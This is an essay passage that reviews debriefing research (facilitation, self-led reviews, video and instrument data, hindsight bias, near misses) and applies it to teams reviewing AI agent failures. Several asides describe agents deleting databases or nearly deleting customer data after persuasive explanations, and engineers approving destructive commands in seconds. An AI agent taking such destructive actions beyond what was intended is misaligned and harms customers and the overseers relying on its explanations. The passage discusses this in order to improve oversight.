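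Instructors who facilitated well had crews who analysed the flight in more depth. The correlation between instructors' and crews' overall scores was 0.68. Dismukes and colleagues concluded that facilitation works, but the data don't establish this, because one person scored both the instructor and the crew from the same tapes, and a talkative, thoughtful crew can make any instructor look skilful. Nobody measured how the crews flew later.

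The word counts don't depend on anyone's judgement, though, and they fit what Bliss and colleagues saw at the National Training Center, where trained facilitators also drifted into lecturing. *Okay, let's talk*, a study of short debriefings in real operating theatres, similarly reports that team members spoke mostly to the facilitator in the sessions with the lowest ratings. The airline instructors were experienced and committed, but several volunteered that they hadn't had enough training in facilitation. A company that asks its most senior engineer to run a review without that training should expect similar problems.

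### Trials of self-led and facilitated debriefs

If many facilitators talk too much, teams might do as well without one. *Looking in the mirror* (Boet and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 50 trainee anaesthetists, who each managed a simulated crisis. One group then had an ordinary debrief with an expert instructor. Trainees in the other group watched the video of their own performance alone, guided by a rating scale for skills such as decision-making and teamwork. Everyone then managed a second crisis, and two experts scored the videos without knowing who had had an instructor. Both groups improved, and the difference in improvement was not significant (p = 0.58).

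A second trial, *Within-Team Debriefing Versus Instructor-Led Debriefing for Simulation-Based Education* (Boet et al., 2013), studied teams instead of individuals. Each operating-theatre team had a trainee anaesthetist, a trainee surgeon and a nurse. Some teams reviewed their video with an instructor, and others reviewed it by themselves with a one-page form. Performance again improved after both formats, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.52). The published abstract reports 40 teams, while a later review lists 36, of which 17 led their own debrief.

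The trials were too small to show that instructors add nothing. If the 50 trainees were split evenly, a p-value of 0.58 corresponds to a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 on either side. Instructors could therefore be better by as much as 0.7 standard deviations if their group was slightly ahead, or 0.4 if it was slightly behind. The upper figure is as large as the average benefit of debriefing itself. The team trial could have missed an even larger difference. A trial needs about 175 people or teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

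Neither trial had a group without a debrief, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The self-led groups had a video recording and a rating form in place of an instructor, so the trials don't show that a team can do without all three.

The later review, *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* (Kumar and Somerville, 2024), covers 18 studies of students and health professionals. The table gives five of its more informative comparisons.

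| Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 nursing students, South Korea, 2018 | Self-led with a written framework, or facilitator-led | Better nursing skills with a facilitator (p < 0.001); similar knowledge and confidence |
| 55 nursing students, South Korea, 2021 | Student-led or facilitator-led, with the same framework | No significant difference in nursing performance (p = 0.559) |
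| 57 first-year doctors, Hawaii, 2016 | Self-led with a checklist, or facilitator-led | Higher team scores when self-led (14.5 against 13.3) |
| 252 health students, Spain, 2020 | Self-led, facilitator-led, or a combination | Nursing and physiotherapy students rated their teams highest after the combination; no difference in occupational therapy |
| 171 medical students, Switzerland, 2020 | Three minutes of self-led debriefing with written instructions, or none | More time spent on chest compressions and other hands-on care (by 6 percentage points) and better coordination; no significant change in defibrillation |

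The two studies with the clearest differences reached opposite results, and neither is very convincing. In the 2018 study that favoured facilitators, the assessors knew which students had had one. In the Hawaiian study that favoured self-led debriefs, the doctors rated their own teams and the groups weren't comparable at the start. The ratings in the Spanish study also came from the participants, and the burning-building experiment showed how much people's sense of having learned can differ from their scores.

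The Swiss result is more useful to a busy team. A three-minute debrief guided by a sheet of instructions improved two of the three measures of resuscitation, compared with spending the time reading X-rays. Kumar and Somerville conclude that a self-led debrief is better than none, and that it may match a facilitated one for qualified professionals and people who have debriefed before. Engineers who supervise agents have the professional knowledge, but many will never have taken part in a debrief.

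More facilitator time doesn't reliably help either. *Effect of combined individual collective debriefing of participants in interprofessional simulation courses*, a multicentre trial from 2020, compared group debriefing alone with group plus individual debriefing. Across the 30 sessions analysed, teams improved after both formats, with no significant overall difference between them.

### What a script should contain

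One of the best-known debriefing scripts for healthcare instructors is PEARLS, short for "promoting excellence and reflective learning". *Autonomic Dysreflexia in the Peripartum Patient*, a guide to a simulated emergency in a pregnant patient, recommends it for a debrief of 30 to 40 minutes. Under the guide, if a trainee didn't know a drug dose, the instructor can simply tell them. The same approach is sensible for an engineer who didn't know what a Terraform command does. In another script, the Debrief Diamond, the group describes the events, analyzes the reasons for them, and then discusses how to apply the lessons.

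*Helping Teams to Help Themselves* (Eddy, Tannenbaum and Mathieu, 2013) provides the best evidence for giving teams a script when they have no facilitator. In the study, 174 business students in 35 teams worked through four case studies over ten weeks. All the teams ran their own debriefs, but only some used a guided format, which was based on earlier debriefing research and practice. The guided teams worked together better, and teams that worked together better performed better. The researchers randomly assigned whole class sections, of which there were only nine, so a good teacher or a lively class could account for some of the difference.

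Trained facilitators may gain less from a script. In *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings*, facilitators who used a guideline to debrief simulated emergencies covered more new topics and repeated themselves less than those without one. Teamwork in the final case did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.23), but the test had so little statistical power that it could have missed a large effect. The researchers also point out a possible drawback, since debriefs without the guideline seemed to follow learners' concerns more closely.

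A debrief script also sets the topics and their order. Chronological order is the obvious choice, and it suits a recording. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues compared it with Team Dimensional Training, which focuses on how the team worked, among 76 flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The controllers found the Team Dimensional Training debriefs more open, and transcripts of 69 debriefs showed deeper reflection with that method. The study was a quasi-experiment, and it measured the discussion, not later performance.

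An experiment that did measure performance suggests that focusing only on teamwork can limit improvement. Mete (2020), in *After Action Reviews in Teams*, gave 56 three-person teams a creative problem-solving task and one of four kinds of review: about teamwork, about the task, about both, or with no set focus. Teams that discussed only teamwork improved less than teams that discussed both or had no set focus. Reviews with no set focus also led members to share information and help each other more than the combined reviews did.

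The findings are compatible if the flight controllers already knew their technical work well, while Mete's students were still learning the task. But Mete's study had about 14 teams per format, so a repeat could easily give different results. For agent failures, where the technical facts are usually new to everyone, a script should cover more than communication. It could take the team through the transcript in order, then cover handovers and approvals separately.

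Many engineering teams would have to hold reviews by video call. Jarrett (2012), in *The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews in Co-located and Distributed Team Training*, had 123 four-person teams of students operate simulated tanks, either in one room or apart. Teams that held reviews scored higher than teams that didn't. Being apart had no significant effect on performance, knowledge, cohesion, confidence in the team or willingness to speak up, only on how the teams felt about the training. The students had little at stake, so the result doesn't show that video calls work as well as meeting in person after a serious failure, such as deleting a customer's data.

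### Software as the facilitator

Software can already present a script, and a language model can also ask follow-up questions. In *What's My Status?*, Choy, Anania and colleagues (2022) designed debriefing screens for US Navy helicopter crews who train without an instructor. These crews lack an expert, a second opinion on their performance, and someone who remembers what happened. A computer can fairly easily keep a record of events. To replace the second opinion, the researchers suggest asking trainees to rate themselves and then showing automatic scores beside their ratings, because self-ratings match objective measures only moderately well. They discussed these design proposals with experienced naval aviators but did not test them in a trial.

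The trial of computer debriefing in neonatal resuscitation is only indirect evidence about replacing human facilitators. Participants worked alone on laptops, and the trial compared computer debriefing against a control group, not against a human facilitator.

A more modest use is to coach the human facilitator. *Speech recognition technology for assessing team debriefing communication and interaction patterns* presents algorithms for analysing who says what in a debrief. Dismukes and his colleagues needed typed transcripts to find that instructors spoke 61% of the words. A team that records its video calls could have its own facilitator's share a minute after the meeting ends, and many facilitators would be surprised by the figure.

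When a team debriefs an agent failure, a language model could reasonably prepare the timeline, keep to the script and notice when someone hasn't spoken. It should not open the meeting with its own explanation of the cause, because that would repeat the airline instructors' habit of giving the verdict before anyone else has thought about it. If the facilitator runs on the same model as the agent that failed, it may misread the situation the same way, so people should check its timeline against the transcript.

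### When an outsider is worth the cost

Bringing in an outside facilitator often takes less extra time than it seems. A one-hour review with five engineers takes five hours of working time. An outsider who spends two hours reading the transcript and one hour running the meeting raises the total to eight. Three extra hours is a lot for a weekly near miss but very little after the loss of a production database. The outsider can be a colleague from another team who has practised asking questions and can stay quiet for a few seconds after asking one.

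None of these experiments involved a real failure with someone's reputation at stake, so the choice has to rest partly on what facilitators are for. An outsider is most useful when the person who usually chairs the meeting was involved in the failure (for example, as the team head who approved the agent's permissions), when two teams each think the other caused the problem, or when nobody present has debriefed before. The only airline instructor who tried to let a crew lead its own debrief found that the crew needed considerable help, because the pilots only partly understood what a good debrief involved.

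A team that knows the method can probably review frequent, minor failures without a facilitator, as long as it has a script and the transcript. In nearly all the trials where self-led groups did about as well as facilitated ones, the self-led groups had a form or checklist, and Boet's groups also had video. An outsider could lead the first few reviews and then hand over the script. After that, someone other than whoever was supervising the agent should read out the questions. Everyone should write down an answer before the discussion starts, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence what the others remember.

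## Trials of video, instrument data and other recordings

Writing answers down before a discussion stops people from influencing each other's memories. It can't correct a memory that was already wrong, but a recording can. In trials, adding video to a debrief has usually made little difference to later performance, while hospitals that debriefed staff with measurements from real resuscitations saw clear improvements in technique. These results differ in large part because the studies compared different things.

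### What people misremember

*Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* (Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies that compared physicians' ratings of their own work with an outside measure. In five of them, the physicians' ratings were inaccurate before they watched any video. In one study, 30 trainee surgeons practised examining the lower bowel on a simulator that logged what they did. They overestimated how long the task took and how long the patient was in pain, and underestimated how much of the bowel lining they had examined.

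*The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance* (Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues, 2010) describes two biases that a review has to overcome. Confirmation bias leads people to overlook evidence against what they already believe. Hindsight bias changes how they see a past decision once they know the result. After an agent deletes a database, everyone can see that the destroy command was dangerous, and they need the transcript to remind them how sensible the agent's explanation sounded beforehand.

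A record also shows the order of events and includes steps that people missed, such as the replacement of Grigorev's state file. Two engineers working from memory could spend half a meeting arguing about something they could settle immediately by checking a timestamp. Hospital staff interviewed for *Is simulation-based team training performed by personnel in accordance with the INACSL* similarly said that video saved time because nobody had to describe what had happened.

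In their review for the Army, Bliss and colleagues recommend using recordings of the action and having team members check each other's accounts to protect against false memories. They also advise facilitators to present the ground truth from several perspectives, since a single camera or log can miss what mattered to someone else.

### Instrumented training ranges

The Army's telescopes and numbered helmets recorded little more than hits. *A Smart Approach for After Action Review Visualization and Analysis* (Phillips, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) describes what a modern Marine Corps range can record. Weapons carry laser emitters, and the system logs shots, works out their effects and tracks each marine's position. It sends the data by radio or, where there is no signal, stores them for later download. Cheap GPS trackers cover some of the gaps. Observers enter other events, such as artillery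 strikes, in a spreadsheet with their time and place, and software combines all the data into a map that the facilitator can replay.

Much of the work remains manual. At the Marine Corps' largest exercises, nearly 100 people work around the clock to run the battle and prepare the review. They piece together much of what happened from accounts by people who saw different parts of it. Each observer also judges by personal experience, so two units that perform equally well can receive different assessments.

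Phillips and colleagues therefore want to turn the raw data into measures that mean the same thing for every unit. They use the logs to calculate how many of the enemy a unit hit and how many of its own members survived. Observers rate decisions on a five-point scale, with written descriptions that run from novice to expert behaviour. The paper describes the measures and some early data from exercises. This is evidence of what a range can record, but it doesn't establish that marines learn more as a result.

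Few debriefs have anything this elaborate. Keiser's review of 91 studies covered 113 after-action reviews. Of these, 92% used technology in the task itself but only 52% used it to give feedback, even though a simulator that can run an exercise can often record it too. Keiser also found little guidance on how best to use technology in a review.

### Adding video to a spoken debrief

*Value of Debriefing during Simulated Crisis Management* (Savoldelli, Naik and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial that separated the effect of video from that of the debrief. Each of 42 trainee anaesthetists managed a simulated cardiac arrest during surgery. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no debrief, a spoken debrief with instructors, or a debrief in which the instructors also played selected video clips and paused for discussion. Everyone then managed a second simulated cardiac arrest with a different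 cause. Two assessors who didn't know who had received which debrief scored the videos for skills such as teamwork and decision-making.

Scores changed by about 1% without a debrief. They rose by 15% after the spoken debrief and 11% after the debrief with video. Both debriefed groups improved significantly more than the group without a debrief, but their improvements did not differ significantly from each other.

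Both kinds of debrief lasted about 20 minutes, so the clips took time away from discussion. The researchers also suspected that the video distracted trainees from what the instructors were saying. But with 14 people in each group, the result is uncertain by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in either direction, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit from video. The spoken-debrief group also started with the lowest average score (8.5 out of 16, against 9.4 for the video group), which left it slightly more room to improve.

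Later studies have mostly found the same. *Debriefing for technology-enhanced simulation* (2014) pooled four studies that compared debriefs with and without video. The effect on measures of time was 0.10, which is close to zero and not statistically significant. A randomised trial of neonatal resuscitation training, *Evaluation of two strategies for debriefing simulation in the development of skills*, had 12 clinicians in each group and also found no significant difference. Both groups were following the procedure almost perfectly by the third scenario, which left little room for a difference to appear.

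People tend to like video. *Effectiveness of video-assisted debriefing versus oral debriefing in simulation-based interdisciplinary health professions* (Rueda-Medina, Reina-Cabello and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which video improved health students' experience of the debrief, their reflection and their satisfaction, without making them more anxious. The trial didn't measure their later performance, and the burning-building experiment is a reason not to assume that it improved. Other studies have found that video can make people self-conscious. According to *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education*, this may be worse when colleagues are also watching.

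The largest pooled result looks more favourable. *Video feedback in education and training* (Fukkink, Trienekens and Kramer, 2011) combined 33 experiments in which 1,058 teachers, nurses, doctors and others watched recordings of themselves dealing with pupils, patients or clients. Their communication skills improved by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. This doesn't contradict the 0.10, because the experiments tested whole training programmes that included video, and about a third had no control group. The experiments show that training with video works, but a similar programme without video might have worked as well.

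### Watching somebody else's debrief

In the experiment by Ellis and colleagues, participants given a "filmed" review watched a film of the experimenter debriefing another player, not a recording of their own performance. The researchers had 112 students play a computer game in which they ran a beer company and had 15 minutes to win as much of the market as possible. They then randomly assigned each student to spend ten minutes being debriefed by the experimenter, watching the film, or taking a break. Everyone played again, starting in a different city.

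Average market share rose from 2.2% to 5.8% after the personal debrief, from 2.1% to 5.0% after the film, and from 1.5% to 3.2% after the break. Together, the two debrief groups improved significantly more than the break group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the film group alone did not improve significantly more than the break group. The researchers had chosen the best film from a collection, so an ordinary recording of a meeting might teach less.

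The result suggests that a good debrief can help people who weren't there, provided they face the same task. Teams running the same agent on similar work are in that position, and watching a ten-minute film is much less disruptive than having an incident of their own. The result isn't evidence about whether replaying one's own mistakes helps.

### Debriefs with data from real resuscitations

Simulated emergencies let researchers control what happens, but they can't show whether patients benefit. In *Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing* (2008), Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues studied real cardiac arrests at a Chicago university hospital. The staff used a defibrillator that measured each chest compression and breath and gave spoken prompts when technique was poor. For a year from March 2006, trainee doctors from the resuscitation teams met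 weekly for about 45 minutes to review two to four recent cases.

The investigators turned important stretches of the defibrillator's recording into slides. One slide covered 20 seconds in which rescuers kept pressing too lightly, despite repeated prompts to press deeper, and gave breaths too fast. The study compared 123 patients treated during the year of debriefs with 101 treated earlier, when staff had the same kind of prompts but no debriefs.

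Wolfe, Zebuhr and colleagues (2014), in *Interdisciplinary ICU Cardiac Arrest Debriefing Improves Survival Outcomes*, studied debriefs in the intensive care unit of a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Within three weeks of a resuscitation, staff reviewed the patient's history, the recorded data and the outcome. About 25 people attended on average, and anyone who worked in the unit could come, even if they had not been at the resuscitation. The study compared 60 resuscitations in the 18 months before the programme with 59 in an 18-month period after it began, excluding a six-month transition.

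| Hospital | Type of result | Measure | Before | With debriefs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | CPR quality | Average compression depth | 44 mm | 50 mm | 0.001 |
| Chicago | CPR quality | Breaths per minute (recommended: 8 to 10) | 18 | 13 | < 0.001 |
| Chicago | CPR quality | Share of time without compressions | 20% | 13% | < 0.001 |
| Chicago | Patient outcome | Heartbeat restored for at least 20 minutes | 45% | 59% | 0.03 |
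| Chicago | Patient outcome | Survived to leave hospital | 9% | 7% | 0.69 |
| Philadelphia | CPR quality | Half-minute periods that met all four quality targets | 29% | 61% | < 0.01 |
| Philadelphia | Patient outcome | Heartbeat restored for at least 20 minutes | 72% | 81% | 0.21 |
| Philadelphia | Patient outcome | Survived to leave hospital | 33% | 52% | 0.054 |
| Philadelphia | Patient outcome | Survived with good brain function | 29% | 50% | 0.036 |

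CPR quality improved clearly in both hospitals, but the evidence that patients did better is much weaker. In Chicago, more patients regained a heartbeat, but the survival percentages correspond to nine survivors in each period. In Philadelphia, 21 of 42 children survived with good brain function after the programme began, compared with 15 of 52 before. If one fewer child in the later group had done well, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The equipment could measure CPR quality only in children aged eight or over, about 30% of the patients, so better CPR in that group can't directly explain the younger children's outcomes.

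Both studies compared an earlier period with a later one, and other things had changed between them. New international resuscitation guidelines came out just before the Chicago debriefs began. In Philadelphia, 54% of the children in the earlier period were on drugs to support their circulation when their hearts stopped, compared with 29% later, so the earlier group may have been sicker. But fewer of the children in the later group had a heart rhythm that a shock can correct. After Wolfe and colleagues adjusted for both differences, the result for brain function remained significant, but only barely.

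The Chicago study's data could have been used to separate the effect of the debriefs from that of the new guidelines. During the year of debriefs, 31 resuscitations happened before that month's trainees had attended a session. If these had gone as badly as the previous year's, the guidelines could hardly have caused the improvement. Edelson and colleagues report only that leaving these cases out didn't significantly change the results.

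*Improving outcomes after pediatric cardiac arrest* is the protocol for a randomised trial based on the Philadelphia programme. It suggests that earlier debriefs for physicians may have failed to improve survival because they reached only the people who had been at the event. The trial tested a package of bedside CPR training and debriefs in 18 intensive care units. The results, reported in 2022, showed no significant improvement in survival with good brain function. This is stronger evidence than either before-and-after study, and gives reason to doubt that data-based debriefs alone produced the large gain in Philadelphia.

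### Why measurements seem to help more than video

Savoldelli and colleagues compared debriefs with and without video, whereas the two hospital studies compared debriefs that used data with no debriefs at all. In Chicago, compression depth improved by 6 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm, an effect size of 0.6, and the effects on breathing rate and interruptions were about as large. These effects are close to the average for debriefing in the 2013 meta-analysis, so a debrief without data might have achieved much of the same improvement. Neither hospital study can establish how much the measurements added.

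Many of the Chicago trainees also had more practice at debriefing than the anaesthetists. Of the 40 trainees who answered a survey at the end of their month on the team, 70% had attended at least two sessions, while the anaesthetists had only one debrief before their second test. Savoldelli and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of video may appear only after several sessions.

These differences could explain the whole contrast. But there are plausible reasons why measurements might be more useful than video, and other studies partly test them.

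Somebody has to select the important moments, because nobody has time to watch everything. The Chicago investigators chose both the cases and the stretches to show. But the instructors in the anaesthetists' trial also selected their clips. An expert did the same in a small trial, included in the review by Pattni and colleagues, of 15 trainees learning to place a tube in a large vein in the neck. Adding the clips to spoken feedback did not make the trainees' self-ratings more accurate. Selection probably makes a recording practical to use but isn't enough to make it helpful. Fukkink and colleagues couldn't test the effect of selection across their 33 experiments, because 61% of them didn't report whether anyone had selected excerpts.

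There is better evidence for comparing the recording with a standard. Fukkink and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 in programmes that gave people a form listing the behaviours to look for, and 0.21 in programmes without one. Whether a programme used a form explained 43% of the variation between studies. The forms were not assigned at random, so programmes that used them may have had other strengths. But the result makes sense, because a trainee without a form may spend the whole video noticing their own voice and posture.

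Studies in the review by Pattni and colleagues also support the use of a standard, at least for self-assessment. Watching an expert's performance made physicians' ratings of themselves more accurate in three of the four studies that tried it, whereas watching their own performance did so in two of eight. In a randomised trial with 51 beginners in endoscopy, those who watched only the expert improved, but those who watched only themselves did not. One study of more experienced surgical trainees found the opposite, perhaps because they already knew what a good operation looked like. For the defibrillator data, the standard was the guidelines, which specify how deep and how fast compressions should be. Guidelines help only if people know them, and just 40% of the Chicago trainees surveyed before the debriefs knew the recommended depth.

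The last explanation is that a recording helps most when it contains something the participants couldn't see for themselves. Savoldelli's trainees had just been through an eight-minute scenario, and their instructors had watched it, so the clips contained little new to anyone. But a doctor doing compressions can't easily tell a depth of 44 mm from 50 mm or count the breaths a colleague is giving. This explanation fits the results, but in both periods the Chicago staff had already been told about individual errors by spoken prompts during the resuscitation, and had sometimes carried on regardless. The slides may have helped because they showed staff a pattern after the emergency was over.

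### What this predicts for agents

A team that runs agents often has a transcript without installing anything, but the trials suggest that a transcript alone will not be enough. If the engineers watched the whole run as it happened, rereading the transcript in a meeting will probably add about as much as video added for the anaesthetists. The transcript should add far more after an overnight run that nobody watched, but none of these studies tested such a case. Even at the Philadelphia debriefs, where some staff had not been at the resuscitation under review, their colleagues had carried it out.

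Somebody should therefore choose a few excerpts before the meeting, including the steps that led to the failure. The full transcript should stay available so that others can check whether the selection favours one explanation. The team also needs a standard to compare the excerpts with, such as a short list of what the agent should do before any destructive command, or the transcript of a run in which it handled the same task well.

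Measurements may be most useful for the people supervising the agent. Logs can often show how many seconds pass between an agent's request for permission and a person's approval, which, like the breathing rate in a resuscitation, is hard to judge from memory. Suppose a team expects its engineers to read the list of affected resources before approving a deletion, and reading it takes about 30 seconds. If the log shows that the typical approval took four seconds, the team has a specific problem to discuss and can check next month whether the figure has changed. It should look at the whole group's approvals, not only those of the engineer on duty when something went wrong, since the others probably approve requests just as quickly.

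A transcript is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. It also usually omits details such as a phone call that distracted the engineer or what a colleague had said about the task that morning. People still have to supply those details from memory, preferably in writing before they see the transcript.

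## Experiments on reviewing failures, successes and near misses

A team that runs hundreds of agent tasks a week can debrief only a few. Most teams pick the ones that went wrong, which makes sense after serious harm, but experiments suggest that people can also learn from reviewing successes. Experiments also suggest that people tend to treat near misses as successes and then take bigger risks.

### Soldiers who also reviewed their successes

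Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, followed 98 soldiers through a navigation course in an elite unit of the Israeli army. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone for several hours, trying to find about five points without looking at a map. Afterwards a commander reviewed the exercise with him for about 15 minutes. Reviews in this unit usually covered only what had gone wrong. In the second week of the course, one company kept to that method, while commanders in the other company also asked about the decisions behind the successful parts of the route.

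The navigation scores in the table depend mainly on how many points a soldier found and how fast he walked. The other rows come from interviews with ten soldiers from each company, who described one success and listed the reasons for it.

| Measure | Reviewed failures and successes | Reviewed failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation score, second exercise of the week | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Navigation score, third exercise | 63.9 | 65.7 |
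| Navigation score, fourth exercise | 76.4 | 71.3 |
| Causes named for a success, before the new method | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Causes named for a success, a week later | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Causes named for a success, after both companies had used the new method | 9.1 | 7.1 |

The company that also reviewed successes gained 30 points, while the other gained 17. Ellis and Davidi report this difference as significant at p = .05, but their F value of 3.795 gives a p value of about .055. The company with the larger gain also started eight points lower, so part of its gain could be a return to normal after a poor start. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. But it finished only about 0.23 standard deviations ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 76 soldiers in the analysis.

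The researchers had to assign whole companies to each method, so differences between the companies or their commanders could also have affected the results. Davidi, who knew what the study predicted, sat in on every review. The army refused to let any soldiers review only successes or go without reviews, so the study can't separate the value of reviewing successes from the value of a more balanced conversation.

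The interviews provide stronger evidence. At the start, soldiers in both companies named about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. After a week of the new reviews, soldiers in one company named seven causes for a success, while those in the other still named four. When the second company switched to the new method two months later, its number also rose to seven, so a lasting difference between the companies probably doesn't explain the result. Soldiers also began to attribute successes more to their planning and studying. However, the new reviews gave soldiers practice in answering questions about successes, which may have helped them name more causes in the interviews, and a longer list of causes may not be more accurate.

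Ellis and Davidi also point out that a review can reveal that a success was accidental. This matters a lot with agents. If one agent checks for a backup before moving a database and another doesn't, both may finish the job, and a team that looks only at results can't tell them apart.

In a later experiment by Ellis, Mendel and Nir (2006), participants who had succeeded or failed at a task reviewed only their correct actions, only their mistakes, or both. *Systematic reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) reports that every kind of review helped after a failure, but people improved most when they discussed both. After a success, people improved most when they discussed only their mistakes. The paper suggests that success makes people feel safe enough to talk about errors, while failure damages their confidence, so they also need to hear what they did right.

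This is one experiment, and Ellis led both it and the review that describes it. If the result holds for engineers, reviewers of a successful run should focus on what the agent or its supervisor did badly rather than on congratulating everyone.

### Why people can learn less from their own failures

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, ran five studies with 1,674 participants to test whether people learn as much from failure as is commonly believed. In one version of the task, participants saw two symbols from an invented script and guessed which one represented an animal. The researchers told some participants they were right and others they were wrong. Either message revealed the answer, because there were only two symbols. Later the participants saw the same symbols and had to pick the one that represented a non-living object. Those who had been told they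 were wrong did worse on this test.

The result also appeared outside the invented script. In a study described in *You Think Failure Is Hard?* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2022), more than 300 telemarketers answered questions about customer service, and after failure feedback their test scores were no better than guessing. The researchers think people stop paying attention because failure hurts their self-esteem. In another of the studies, players who were told they were wrong remembered fewer of their own answers than players who got no feedback. People who watched somebody else play learned as much from that person's failures as from the successes.

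Other researchers have repeated the basic result and found conditions in which it weakens or disappears. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, ran two experiments with 260 adults each. When players earned money for each correct answer, those given success feedback scored 1.23 standard deviations higher than those given failure feedback. When players started with the full payment and lost the same amount for each wrong answer, the gap fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant. Showing players the correct answer also reduced the gap, from 0.71 to 0.31, but this reduction was not significant (p = 0.084), so the evidence for this remedy is weaker than the paper's abstract implies.

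*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more preregistered experiments. Changing the message from "your answer" to "the answer" didn't remove the disadvantage of failure. But the disadvantage disappeared when players had to learn a rule and received a short explanation of it after the feedback. In some conditions, players then learned new material better after failing.

There is also a dispute about whether the game measures learning at all. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that a player who learns nothing may simply stick to a first hunch. If a player guessed that the left symbol was the animal, consistency leads to choosing the right symbol as the object. The game scores that choice as correct if the first guess was right and as wrong if it wasn't. Suppose that 30% of players in each group learn the answer, and the rest stick to their hunch 71% of the time:

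Success group: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.80

Failure group: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29 ≈ 0.50

Both groups learned equally, but the failure group appears to have learned nothing. The same gap appeared in an experiment for the commentary in which participants received no feedback. The *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures"* accepts that consistency matters in some versions but denies that it explains the original results. Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, describes both consistency and tuning out as obstacles in the game.

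Consistency could also explain why people learned well from other players' failures, since observers have no guess of their own to defend. But it doesn't explain why players forgot their own answers after failing.

For a debrief, what reduces the gap matters more than what causes it. A good debrief already explains what should have happened, much like the explanation in the 2024 experiments. The engineer who approved a bad command may still learn less than colleagues do, so it makes sense to invite people who run similar agents but weren't involved. Fishbach also suggests asking people to advise others after a failure of their own, because this restores some confidence and makes them think about the problem. The engineer could write advice for whoever supervises the agent next.

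### Knowing how it ended

Everyone at a debrief of a failure knows the result, and two experiments show how much that can distort their judgment. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read no ending, while others read one of four possible endings, presented as what had really happened. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the rest of the passage. On average, people who read no ending gave the British about a 34% chance of winning, while people who had read that the British won gave them about 57%. In a further experiment, telling people to answer as if they didn't know the ending did not remove the bias.

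Hindsight bias affects how predictable an event seems, while outcome bias affects how good a decision seems. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to judge other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon chose to perform a heart operation with a known risk of death. Students rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient survived, although they knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known. The students whom the researchers asked said the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings, but it still did.

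Transcripts offer an easy partial remedy for hindsight bias. Before the meeting, somebody can cut the transcript just before the decisive step and ask two engineers who haven't heard about the incident what they would approve. If both would have approved the step, the team should look at what the approval screen showed and spend less time on the person who approved it. These experiments didn't test that procedure in a debrief, but it recreates the condition in which Fischhoff's readers didn't know the outcome.

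Outcomes also influence which events people review. Ellis and Davidi cite a study in which managers recommended more intensive learning the worse the result was. If two engineers approve the same vague command and only one loses data, only that engineer is likely to have a debrief.

### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated managers who had near misses about as highly as those who succeeded, and rated both differently from those who failed.

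Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments tested how near misses affect later decisions. In one experiment, described in the paper's electronic companion, all participants saw the same data about failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information felt less at risk and chose riskier options.

Feeling safer after a near miss can be rational. Suppose a team thinks a command causes harm either 5% or 30% of the time and considers both equally likely. Its average estimate is 17.5%, which should fall to about 12% after three harmless uses. But Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. A near miss is also evidence of greater risk, because it shows that the dangerous step can happen. A team that had never seen its agent try to delete live data should become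 more worried after the first attempt, even if the attempt failed.

How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect on the risks they take later. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur then took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in groups with different amounts of real experience of the hazards.

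In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She thinks the description mainly changes how bad the consequences seem, not how likely they seem. Nobody yet knows which view prevails when a group includes people who hold each, as a debrief does.

Near misses may affect real behaviour less than they affect choices in an experiment. Dillon describes an earlier study of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state shortly before Hurricane Fran approached. The unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. Most people have strong reasons to take a hurricane seriously, though, and an engineer may not have equally strong reasons to check the fortieth command they approve in a day.

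These researchers define a near miss as a bad outcome avoided by chance, but with an agent, a safeguard may have prevented it instead. A team's report that "the permission check blocked the deletion" is reassuring if the check covers every route to the database. If the agent happened to use the only route with a check, "the agent came within one command of deleting customer data" is more accurate. OpenAI also had warnings before July 2026, as the case report below describes.

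### Rockets, surgeons and airlines

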